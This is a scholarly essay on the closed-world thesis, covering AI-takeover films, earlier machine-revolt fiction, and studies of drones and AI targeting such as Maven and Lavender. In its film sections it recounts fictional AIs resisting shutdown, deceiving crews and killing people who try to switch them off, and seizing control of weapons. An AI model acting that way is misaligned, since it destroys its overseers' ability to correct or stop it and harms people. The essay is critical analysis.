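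Selfridge is probably the best link between military computing and the psychology of the 1960s. He had studied under Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wilcox (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, argues that historians have wrongly treated cybernetics and AI as separate subjects because the two fields had split by the mid-1960s, and Selfridge's career supports her argument. In 1958 he described a scheme called Pandemonium, in which many small processes, or "demons", each look for one feature of a letter, others add up the evidence for each letter, and a last one picks the letter with the most support. Ulric Neisser, who worked with Selfridge, used the scheme to explain human reading in *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which Edwards treats as the field's coming of age.

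But Neisser had also taken a master's degree at Swarthmore College, where he went to study with Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, and in his book he argues that people actively construct what they see. A historian could use his career to trace cognitive psychology to either Lincoln Laboratory or prewar Berlin. Only the pages on particular experiments would show how much he took from each. In 1976 Neisser published *Cognition and Reality*, which criticized information-processing psychology for neglecting how people perceive and remember in ordinary life.

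## Films about machines taking over

Edwards uses films as evidence about the Cold War, alongside budgets and laboratory careers. He reads a film as a symptom of its time. A critic working this way looks past the story to the conditions that may have produced it, and matches the film's images with whatever worried people when it came out. Such matches can be illuminating, but they are easy to find. For example, critics have read *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), in which alien copies replace the people of a small town, both as a warning about communists and as one about the conformity that anticommunists demanded.

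In *We Defend Every Place*, Edwards argues that real military computers made stories about thinking machines believable, and that the stories in turn tied together scattered facts about computers, missiles and war rooms. To establish either claim, a historian needs testimony from the filmmakers, the date when they had the idea, or a record of what people did after seeing the film.

### The Terminator

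James Cameron made *The Terminator* (1984) on a fairly small budget. In the film, machines rule a ruined planet in 2029, and Kyle Reese, a soldier from that time, explains how they took over. A company called Cyberdyne Systems built a defense computer, Skynet, for the commands that ran America's bombers and missile warning. The armed forces connected Skynet to everything and trusted it to run it all. It became intelligent, concluded that all people were a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and started a nuclear war. The survivors fight on under John Connor, so the machines send a cyborg back to 1984 to kill his mother, Sarah, before he is born. The cyborg goes through the Sarah Connors in the Los Angeles telephone directory in order, and she is the third.

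Edwards starts with the film's settings, which are nearly all indoors, in vehicles or on city streets at night. The people of 2029 live in bunkers and use burned-out television sets as fireplaces. The characters reach nature only twice, when Sarah and Reese rest for a few hours in a wood, still hiding under a bridge, and when Sarah drives off toward the mountains of Mexico. Edwards reads these scenes as the green world serving as the last refuge from apocalypse. He also counts dogs, which can sense the cyborgs, as a link to that world. This seems a stretch, since the dogs serve as sentries at the bunkers.

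Edwards's account of the characters is more persuasive. The audience sometimes sees through the cyborg's eyes, with menus and columns of figures laid over the scene. The cyborg follows its orders perfectly and has no other purpose. But Reese is nearly as single-minded. He dismisses a gunshot wound with "Pain can be controlled" and describes a future in which people live as a permanent garrison. In his 1995 essay, Edwards calls the pair "twisted mirror images". Sarah begins as a waitress who cannot balance her checkbook. She learns to make explosives, orders the wounded Reese to his feet as if she were his sergeant, and crushes the machine in a metal press in an automated factory. People in this story defeat military machines by becoming more like them. The filmmakers probably chose this parallel, since the plot would also have worked with a warm and funny rescuer from the future.

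Edwards then turns to the news of the early 1980s, citing NORAD's computer failures, the missile shield, Strategic Computing and the spread of robots through factories. He explains Sarah in the same way. Divorce and single motherhood had reached record levels, women held 10 to 13 percent of American military jobs by 1985, and there were serious proposals to raise their share of the Air Force to half.

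Edwards's claim about causes is weaker, because he offers no testimony from Cameron or from audiences. Cameron has traced the film to a nightmare he had while ill in Rome, in which a metal torso dragged itself out of an explosion. He had the dream before Reagan announced the missile shield in March 1983. Edwards could plausibly reply that the dream inspired the metal skeleton and the politics of the period inspired Skynet. But he also calls the plot standard horror-movie fare, and horror films tend to take place indoors and at night whether or not they include a computer. In *Halloween* (1978), a silent, seemingly unstoppable killer pursues a young woman through dark houses, and the film has no military plot. The enclosed spaces are therefore poor evidence of Cold War influence, but Skynet's military role is much better.

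### WarGames and 2001

The computer in *WarGames* (1983) also works for the military, but it is not hostile to anyone. Naomi Mandel describes the film in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay for the electronic book review. At the start, missile crews receive what they believe is a real order to fire, and some refuse to turn their keys. Officials respond by taking people "out of the loop" and giving the launch decision to a computer that plays out a third world war around the clock, looking for ways to improve its score. Its designer, Stephen Falken, had used games to study how machines learn.

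David Lightman, a teenager looking for new computer games, dials into the system and picks "Global Thermonuclear War". NORAD's screens show a Soviet attack that is not happening. Falken persuades the general in charge not to retaliate, but the program keeps playing and tries to launch the missiles itself. David gets it to play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that nobody can win, and it reaches the same conclusion about nuclear war.

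Mandel quotes Edwards's remark that the program has "neither comprehension of, nor stakes in, reality", and compares this with other critics' readings of the film as a story about childish technology that needs adult guidance. She thinks these readings miss what is new in the film. The officers at NORAD have to learn to treat a picture on a screen as evidence of what a program is doing, and that may have little to do with events outside. The staff of Igloo White had the same problem when a white worm disappeared from their map.

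In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's two writers, describes how it came to be made. Edwards's reading of *The Terminator* lacks such testimony. The idea for *WarGames* came from a television documentary about the physicist Stephen Hawking. Lasker imagined a scientist who might need a brilliant young protégé, and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, was already thinking about a clever delinquent. The nuclear plot came later, from research they did mostly in 1979. They toured NORAD, where its commander, General James Hartinger, told them that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take humans out of the loop so the system could move faster.

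Lasker's story supports Edwards on one point, because a general at NORAD confirmed the film's central worry to the writers in person. But it also shows why matching a film with the news of its release year is risky. Mandel connects the script with the uproar over PD-59, a 1980 nuclear directive from President Carter that critics took to mean the United States thought it could win a nuclear war. The uproar may well have influenced particular lines, but it came after most of the writers' research, and Reagan's missile shield came later still.

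In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 belongs to a civilian space agency. It runs a ship on its way to Jupiter and is the only one awake on board who knows the real purpose of the voyage. HAL reports a fault in an antenna part, but the two waking astronauts find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips. It kills four of the five crew members and tells the survivor, Dave Bowman, that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units one by one.

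Kubrick's film never explains HAL's behavior, but the 1984 sequel, *2010*, does. Edwards summarizes the explanation as mental illness, which a computer scientist cures by erasing HAL's traumatic memories. In the sequel's dialogue, the illness comes from an order to lie to the crew. The order fits the closed-world thesis, since Cold War officials kept secrets by habit and the mission's planners hid their discovery from the Soviet Union. But a private company could cause the same conflict by telling its computer to hide something from its staff.

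### Colossus, the machine that does its job

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is based on a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. The United States government gives a computer, Colossus, permanent control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war. Its designer, Charles Forbin, tells reporters that it cannot think creatively. Colossus then detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, that American intelligence had missed, and demands a link to it. A test program that should take more than 1,100 seconds finishes in 6.45, and Forbin tells the President that the machine's computing power has grown roughly 200-fold.

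The two governments cut the link between the machines. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at the United States, and the leaders restore the link too late to save a Soviet oil complex and the town around it. The machines combine. They have the Soviet designer killed, execute two American programmers who try to overload the system, and set off two warheads in their silos when technicians try to disarm the missiles. By the last scenes, the combined machine has ordered half a million people off Crete to make room for its successor, and it announces to the world that it is the new ruler.

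Critics usually read the story as a symptom of its time. The essay *Colossus*, on the University of Southern California's Scalar site, connects the film with unease about computer networks, the generational revolt of the late 1960s, and the faith in automation that kept the war in Vietnam going. It notes that the film reached theaters a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. That timing is weaker evidence of a link than it seems. Jim Fehlinger wrote a long commentary on the film for a mailing list of Extropians, an early group of transhumanists. He says Universal disliked the film's gloom and held it back for a year. If so, the studio had the film before ARPANET's first connection, and the novel is older still.

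Transhumanists hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits. *Colossus and the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2001) gives a transhumanist reading that takes the machine literally. Fehlinger sees an accidental runaway process, in which a machine improves its own software, becomes better at improving it, and soon exceeds its makers' understanding. He expects a mainstream critic to see a parable of Cold War paranoia or heartless bureaucracy instead. Neither government could have prevented the runaway, because each built its machine in secret. Fehlinger also notes that Colossus uses violence only when people resist it, and he finds its long-term intentions believable and even kind.

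Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long review by a critic of interface design, argues instead that Colossus carries out its instructions too well. In this reading, Colossus has been told to prevent war and optimizes for that alone. Wars have killed somewhere between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that only counts lives would accept a million deaths to end war for good. It takes control of weapons and upgrades itself because both help with the assignment, and it kills people who try to switch it off. The reviewer objects only to the idea that engineers would build such a machine without an off switch.

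The closed-world thesis is most useful for explaining why Colossus has no off switch. If a deterrent is meant to be safe from interference by spies or frightened officials, leaving out the switch looks like a feature. Cold War strategy therefore explains why the characters build Colossus as they do, but not what happens afterwards, which follows from giving a capable machine one goal and no way for people to correct it. A machine with a peaceful assignment could cause the same kind of trouble. The Scalar essay attributes the machine's behavior to a drive for power and self-preservation, but Colossus wants little for itself, and its closing speech promises the peace that the government ordered.

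HAL and the *WarGames* computer both pursue tasks that people gave them. Only Skynet turns on humanity because it sees people as enemies, and it has become the standard example of a machine takeover.

### Losing control without a thinking machine

Two 1964 films feature war rooms and the dread of nuclear war but no thinking machine. In Sidney Lumet's *Fail-Safe*, an equipment failure sends American bombers toward Moscow, and their crews have orders to ignore voices on the radio after a certain point, including the President's. Flood notes that the story takes place in four enclosed settings: a room under the White House, a command center in Nebraska, a conference room at the Pentagon and the cockpit of a bomber. One bomber gets through, and the President orders the destruction of New York to convince the Soviet leaders that the attack was an accident.

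In Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has built a doomsday device that will kill everyone if a bomb lands on its territory. Nobody can disarm the device, because a threat that people can cancel deters less. But the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it, so the device can't deter the attack. One bomber with a damaged radio misses the recall order and drops its bomb, which sets off the device.

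These films are probably better examples of the closed world than *The Terminator*. Their siege mentality and sealed rooms come from nuclear strategy, and the disaster follows from procedures that people designed to be unstoppable. They also show that films could express the Cold War fear of losing control without intelligent machines. A screenwriter could dramatize a nuclear accident with a faulty circuit or a mad general. The idea of a machine with purposes of its own had to come from elsewhere, and much of it already existed.

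### Older stories

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman running a sheep farm in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving much as Darwin had said animals did, only faster. He argued that people were becoming their servants by feeding and repairing them, and proposed, with at least some irony, a war to the death against every machine. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines as a precaution.

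Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which appeared in Prague in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor. His robots are living workers that a factory makes from artificial flesh. Owners buy them to replace laborers, and governments use them as soldiers. They rise up and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Audiences who remembered the First World War and the Russian Revolution easily understood Čapek's worries.

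The enclosed spaces have a precedent in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which described a sealed world and a green refuge decades before war rooms had computer screens. In the story, people live alone in underground cells while a vast machine feeds them and carries their messages, and they come to worship it. One man climbs to the surface, finds grass and hills, and learns that people are living outside. The machine then breaks down, and the society that depends on it dies.

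In a talk he prepared around 1951 for a discussion group in Manchester, Alan Turing argued that if machines could learn from experience, they would soon outstrip human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, a Victorian satire. Turing knew military computing from breaking codes for the British government during the war, but his argument does not depend on a weapon or an enemy.

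Butler and Čapek imagined machine takeovers before the Cold War, which is a serious problem for the claim that the fear would not exist without closed-world discourse. The Cold War supplied a new version of the story. In Butler, machines gain control gradually as people come to depend on them. In Čapek, exploited workers take it by revolt. In stories after 1945, a central computer could take control in a moment, because people had already connected it to weapons that could destroy a country in an afternoon. Edwards's history explains this change well.

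The closed-world thesis explains less about why the Terminator story continued once the Soviet Union was no longer the enemy. Cameron released *Terminator 2* in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. In one scene the young John Connor asks why Skynet would attack Russia, since the Russians are now friends. The Terminator answers that Russia's counterattack will destroy Skynet's enemies in America, so the Cold War remains in the film only as a means for Skynet to attack them.

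### Reagan at the movies

Historians can trace an effect of *WarGames* on government, though not the one a theory of takeover fears would suggest. Lasker's parents had often hosted the Reagans for dinner, and he arranged a screening at Camp David through Nancy Reagan on June 4, 1983, the day after the film opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, told MEL Magazine that the room was quiet afterwards until Mrs. Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

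Four days later the President put much the same question to General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a meeting with officials and members of Congress. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and meetings, Reagan signed a directive in September 1984, NSDD-145, that put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of the security of government computers and telecommunications. Congress later took away the agency's authority over civilian computers. Legislators also showed clips from the film in hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws.

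Reporters also spread the alarm. Mandel cites the historian Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organization asked officials whether the film's plot could happen. Schulte calls the episode a "media panic".

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told the magazine that no other work had influenced American cybersecurity policy so directly. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* makes a similar claim. Both accounts draw on Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* for the story of Reagan's question, so they do not confirm each other. The film probably did more to get the President's attention than to give the government a new idea, because officials had been working on the problem for years. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes a Ford administration directive that told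 the NSA to help protect private networks from interception. Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had also long been warning the Pentagon about intruders.

All of these measures concerned people breaking into computers, so Washington seems to have worried about the film's teenage hacker rather than its machine that would not stop playing. In the MEL Magazine interviews, only David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was a model for the film's hero, claims that the film led the armed forces to put more humans back in the loop, and he offers no document as evidence. Weinberg denies that any film shaped Reagan's views on nuclear weapons, which he says the President had formed long before. Weinberg was a loyal aide and had reason to protect Reagan from the charge that movies guided his policy, but the dates support him.

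President Joe Biden had a similar experience forty years later, in 2023, when he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, the aide who watched with him, told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October, but he had already met the heads of the main AI companies about safety in May, two months before the film opened.

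### What audiences take from films

The ideology reading would be stronger if films had taught the public to fear machines. Many people assume they have. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says pop culture has "huge power" over how people think. Few researchers have tried to measure this influence.

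The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series, including several with killer robots, they had seen from a list. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so the stories were already in mind when the weapons came up. The researchers also tested whether people objected more when a question called the weapons "killer robots". They summarized their findings on the site Good Authority.

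Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when the film questions came first. When asked to explain their views in their own words, few people mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

The result counts against the idea that activists frighten the public with movie images, but it has limits. With about 500 people in each half, and opinion split roughly evenly on a yes-or-no question, the standard error of the difference between the halves is

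√(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points,

so a shift of less than about 6 points could pass for chance. Reminding someone of *The Terminator* is also a weak treatment, because almost every adult in the sample had grown up with the image. The survey could not compare them with Americans who had never come across it. And the link among heavy viewers may run the other way, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about them. Heavy viewing does not go with a general hostility to technology. Other surveys have linked science-fiction viewing with support for AI and gene editing.

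The main difficulty for the ideology reading is that Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, not about a machine takeover. A person can want a soldier to make the decision to kill without believing that machines will ever seize power, as many soldiers do. Bode et al. (2024) write in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence the public at all, and that most studies of opinion on such weapons cover one country. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed campaigners against autonomous weapons and watched them at their events, because scholars often assert a link between popular culture and policy but seldom check it against observation. A direct test of whether films influence the public would randomly assign people to watch *Colossus* or an unrelated thriller,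 then ask them some months later how likely they thought a machine takeover was.

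## Studies of drones and autonomous weapons

Scholars have also applied Edwards's history to the wars the United States has fought since 2001, studying remotely piloted drones and the software that helps choose whom to attack. Evidence from actual strikes can show more about military practice than films, but most of the systems are secret and the scholars have seldom seen them.

### Closing the world again

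The central figure is Lucy Suchman, who often led the debates in CPSR's Palo Alto chapter in the 1980s and later taught at Lancaster University. Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, argues that closed-world discourse outlived the Soviet Union. In her field, an "imaginary" is a shared picture of the future that draws money and talent toward a technology before anyone has built it. In the 1990s American planners turned from superpower war to insurgents and terrorists, and the armed forces built networks of sensors to find them. The networks soon collected more data than anyone could look at. By 2011 the Air Force had archived 400,000 hours of drone video, which one person watching nonstop would need almost 46 years to get through. Suchman argues that officials now offer AI as the way to identify targets in this surplus of data, and so to restore a closed world.

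She works mainly from military briefing papers, Air Force reports, notices to contractors, and recordings of public meetings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in a defense act for 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and its other members came from technology companies, defense and intelligence agencies, and universities with military funding. Its 750-page final report reached Congress in March 2021 and called for much more spending. These sources are good evidence of what officials promise when they want money, but weaker evidence of what targeting officers believe.

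The largest version of this promise is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the sensors and weapons of every service. Vice Admiral Jeffrey Trussler conceded in 2021 that the services were still trying to define it. When contractors asked the Pentagon's AI center what kind of data they would have to prepare, and how much, officials said they could not give that level of detail. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a related cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, but Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021. Suchman takes the plan's vagueness as a sign that the vision comes before any workable design. But large procurement programs are often vague at the start, and this one also had to get rival services to agree on data formats, which would be hard with or without AI.

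### The loop and the picture

American officers commonly describe fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. The Air Force colonel John Boyd, a former fighter pilot, devised this "OODA loop". A pilot sees another aircraft, works out whose it is and what it can do, chooses a maneuver and makes it. The other pilot is doing the same, and each maneuver makes the opponent's last observation out of date. The pilot who completes the cycle faster can keep the other reacting to a situation that has already changed.

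Boyd's later diagram is more complicated than the four-step version in the textbooks. Most of the detail is in the "orient" step, where he listed cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and new information. He also drew arrows that bypass "decide", because he thought experienced fighters mostly act directly from their understanding of the situation. A force whose members understood the situation the same way would need few explicit orders.

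Situational awareness is the state that the first two steps should produce. The engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the Air Force, gave the standard definition: perceiving the things and events around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. In a 1997 report, Endsley and a colleague called it, more loosely, "knowing what is going on". They extended the concept from the cockpit to the whole globe and predicted that the volume of sensor data would require automation. One of their examples was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from Reagan's missile defense program for orbiting interceptors that could attack certain kinds of threat on their own.

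Robert Work told a commission meeting in January 2021 that the aim was to make sure that the "commander's perceived reality equals actual reality". He said AI tools would not always be right, but guaranteed that they would be right more often than people facing a flood of data.

### Ambiguity as noise

Suchman objects to the idea that such a reality is already there for sensors to pick up. In Shannon's theory, noise corrupts a message between sender and receiver, so there is always an original message to recover. But a village has no sender, and whether a man there counts as a fighter depends on what he is doing, on his ties to other people, and on which of those ties the law of war treats as taking part in hostilities. She argues that the military treats this ambiguity as noise to filter out, although it is part of the situation.

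Suchman's main example is a NATO air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, in September 2009. Taliban fighters had stolen two trucks carrying fuel for NATO troops, which got stuck on a sandbank, where a crowd gathered. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, watched grainy video from a bomber until it left to refuel. He could get more aircraft only by reporting that his troops were in contact with an enemy. They were not, but he declared an imminent threat. When F-15s arrived, their pilots repeatedly questioned the order, and the German controller told them that everybody down there was hostile. The bombs killed more than 100 people, most of them probably civilians. Suchman draws on a study by Christiane Wilke, who worked from transcripts and other documents that the NATO command had assembled.

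The Kunduz airstrike supports Suchman in one important respect, since better cameras would not have stopped Klein. But the people on the ground heard the pilots' doubts and overrode them, and a stricter check on the words "troops in contact" might have saved the crowd without anyone giving up the belief in an objective reality. Suchman needs that belief herself, because her remedy is investigative reporting, and she praises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism for building the most reliable database of people killed by drones. A count can be reliable only if there is a fact about who died. Her argument is stronger as the narrower claim that the military treats its own categories as though they were observations.

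She has good evidence for the narrower claim. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under that rule, a low count of civilian deaths partly reflects how the dead were classified.

### What the drone crews saw

In *From a View to a Kill*, the geographer Derek Gregory (2011) thinks that drone crews feel close to the fighting, rather than detached from it as critics often suggest when they say that drones turn killing into a video game. He draws on published interviews, a pilot's memoir, military reports and the transcript of one disastrous mission. Crews in Nevada told reporters that they were only 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen. They could hear gunfire and a soldier calling for help, and they came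 to know the American troops they were protecting, but not the Afghans around them.

The mission took place in Uruzgan province on February 21, 2010. An American Special Forces team was moving in to search a village when a gunship spotted three vehicles about five miles away, and a Predator drone took over the tracking. The drone's crew hoped that the cylindrical objects some people carried were rifles, and one said the truck would make "a beautiful target". When an image analyst reported at least one child, the pilot complained that analysts were quick to call out children but not rifles. The travelers got out to pray, and the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The pilot passed on a count of 21 military-aged males and two possible children, then described the two as adolescents.

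Helicopters attacked when the vehicles were 12 miles from the village and no longer heading toward it. They killed at least 23 people, all civilians, many of them from an ethnic group that had traditionally opposed the Taliban. An Air Force investigation concluded that the pilot's desire to find weapons had biased his reporting.

Gregory chose Uruzgan because a transcript exists, so the case cannot show how often crews behave this way. In Kunduz the roles were reversed, with the airmen hesitating and the officer on the ground pressing for the attack. Both strikes were labeled "troops in contact", which speeds up a strike and cuts short the checks on who might be hit. In Uruzgan the air operations center applied the label when the vehicles were miles from any American.

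Some of Gregory's evidence also supports defenders of drones. A drone can watch a place for hours, which a jet cannot. For targets chosen in advance, military lawyers review the images and the estimates of civilian harm over 36 to 40 hours, and they are also present in the operations center during urgent strikes. One of them claimed that drone surveillance let lawyers apply the law of war with almost mathematical precision. *The Wall Street Journal* argued that no earlier aircraft had distinguished fighters from civilians so well. This is surely true compared with the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Gregory replies that the lawyers advise the side that is shooting, and that the law lets a commander accept some civilian deaths for a military gain that he assesses himself.

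The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argues that a weapon that can hit exactly the person you choose does not make you any better at choosing, a point nearly every later critic repeats. In *A Theory of the Drone*, published in French in 2013, he also argues that targeted killing replaces combat with a manhunt, which Gregory (2016), in *The Territory of the Screen*, sums up as a change from battlefield to hunting ground. Chamayou reasons from published sources and opens his book with the Uruzgan transcript. Geographical Imaginations' *Eyes in the sky* calls the Uruzgan strike canonical and notes that Lauren Wilcox built a 2016 article on the same transcript. Several well-known studies therefore agree partly because they read the same document.

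### Kill lists and databases

Jutta Weber, who studies technology at the University of Paderborn, looks at how names get onto the lists. Her main case is the "disposition matrix", a database that the Obama administration built for hunting terrorism suspects. Officials described it to a newspaper in 2012, and Mother Jones (2012) quoted the report. The matrix listed suspects' names alongside the resources available for tracking them, including sealed indictments and secret operations, and officials expected to keep adding names for years.

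In her abstract for *'Find, Fix, Finish'*, Weber argues that the logic of databases and data mining encourages the production of possible future targets. The designers of a traditional database must decide in advance what each record contains. Many newer databases accept records with any structure, so an agency can store phone logs, travel bookings and photographs first and look for a use later. Data mining then searches for people who resemble known suspects or have contact with them. If a suspect phones 50 people and each of them phones 50 others, as many as 2,500 people are two steps from the suspect. Weber's main article on the subject is *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases* (2016).

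Her account of what such software makes easy is convincing. But the matrix is secret, and its staff may have worked through a short list by hand. To show that the software lengthened the list, a researcher would need to know how many names came from data mining and how many from informants or captured documents.

### A history of drones that failed

In *Drone Flight and Failure* (2014), Katherine Chandler found from archives in Washington, Maryland and San Diego that the Navy first gave the code name "drone" in 1936 to a remote-controlled aircraft that gunners used for target practice. In the Second World War the Navy briefly used television-guided drones as weapons. After the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot in 1960, the military adapted another practice target, the Firebee, for reconnaissance, and flew it more than 3,000 times over Southeast Asia.

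Katherine Chandler's later book, *Unmanning*, adds archives in Tel Aviv and continues to 1992. Beryl Pong's review in *Society and Space*, "Unmanning by Katherine Chandler", describes the book's five projects, which people at the time judged failures. The last is an Israeli drone whose sale to the United States led to a large FBI bribery case. Pong contrasts this history of crashes and blurred images with Chamayou's account of the drone as an all-seeing eye. Chandler's account better fits the records of Igloo White, the closed world's earlier attempt at an automated battlefield, where the sensors also detected much less than their owners claimed.

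Chandler also examines one of the first strikes by an armed drone, on February 4, 2002, when a CIA Predator killed three men in eastern Afghanistan. Villagers described the men as peasants collecting scrap metal. The Pentagon insisted that they were "not innocents" and an appropriate target, partly on the basis of images from the same drone camera that had been used to pick them out. (Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, wrongly dates the first killing by an armed drone in Afghanistan to 2007, five years after this strike.)

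### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, then still at the Pentagon, signed the memo that set up Project Maven to automate the analysis of drone video. People labeled 150,000 images in 38 categories, and a program adjusted its settings until its labels matched theirs. Engineers call the human labels "ground truth", but a program trained this way learns to predict what the labelers would have said. One reported category was "ISIS pickup truck". Video can show a pickup, but someone had to judge that it belonged to ISIS before training began.

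Google supplied some of Maven's software until 2018, when employees objected. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* quotes their open letter, in which they wrote that the company "should not be in the business of war". Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google and in 2022 gave the project to the agency that processes its satellite and aerial images. In 2024 the data company Palantir won a $480 million Army contract for the Maven Smart System, which gathers information from many sources into one display. Palantir's underlying platform also lets users ask questions about their data through a chatbot.

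Work has defended such systems on moral grounds. He told the commission in February 2021 that a study of nearly a thousand engagements in Afghanistan had traced half of the attacks on civilians or other protected targets to mistaken identity, and that humans had made all of those mistakes. He said AI might do better, so the military had a moral duty to find out. His figure shows that mistaken identity is a problem, but not whether AI would solve it, since humans had also made all the correct identifications.

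Suchman had already rejected the idea in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, and the site Intimacies of Remote Warfare quotes her judgment that AI "can only" make such operations worse. That is too strong, because a program that reliably spotted children in drone video might have saved lives in Uruzgan, where an analyst saw a child and the crew dismissed the sighting. Her better point is that testing accuracy requires an independent record of who the dead were, which the military seldom has. The reporter Azmat Khan and her team reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018 and visited strike sites. Khan found death rates far above the official ones and few signs that anyone had investigated on the ground. If a program's training labels came from assessments like these, it could score very well by repeating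 the military's mistakes.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Reports about Gaza suggest that human review can become cursory when a commander wants targets quickly. Suchman's 2025 essay discusses two Israeli systems that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. The Gospel proposed buildings to bomb. Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and marked about 37,000 as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. At that rate, one officer could approve the entire list in about five 40-hour weeks.

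Abraham's sources also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten, which would mean some 3,700 people. Errors on this scale are easy to produce when fighters are a small part of the population. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 10,000 are fighters, and that a program finds 90 percent of them and wrongly marks only 1 percent of everyone else. It marks 180 fighters and 98 others, so

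98 ÷ 278 ≈ 35 percent

of the people on its list are not fighters, although the program is right about almost 99 percent of the population. A 20-second check for sex would remove only the women.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts examined each target independently. Nobody outside the army can audit its account or Abraham's. Early in the war, the army's spokesman said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy", and Suchman concludes that the case for AI targeting has shifted from precision to speed. The spokesman, however, was describing the bombing in general. Abraham also reports that officers had loosened the limits on civilian deaths. Under those limits, bombing from a list compiled slowly on paper would still have killed many people.

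Drones in Ukraine are becoming more autonomous mostly because of jamming. A pilot steers a small explosive drone by radio and often loses the signal in the last few hundred meters, when the drone drops low or comes near a jammer. Both sides have therefore fitted drones with small computers that lock onto a target the pilot has picked and steer the rest of the way. The pilot still chooses the target but can no longer call the drone back. Some manufacturers claim that their drones can also find targets themselves, which is hard to check from wreckage.

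### Who sets the limits

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Most weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions such as defending ships and bases against sudden attack. Supporters consider this standard workable because a missile can hit a ship before a sailor has time to react. Critics question whether looking at a target's name on a screen for 20 seconds would count as appropriate judgment.

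In 2026 the argument over autonomous weapons became a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI the previous summer, and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that such contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic kept its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said that it had secured limits of its own. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge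 in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

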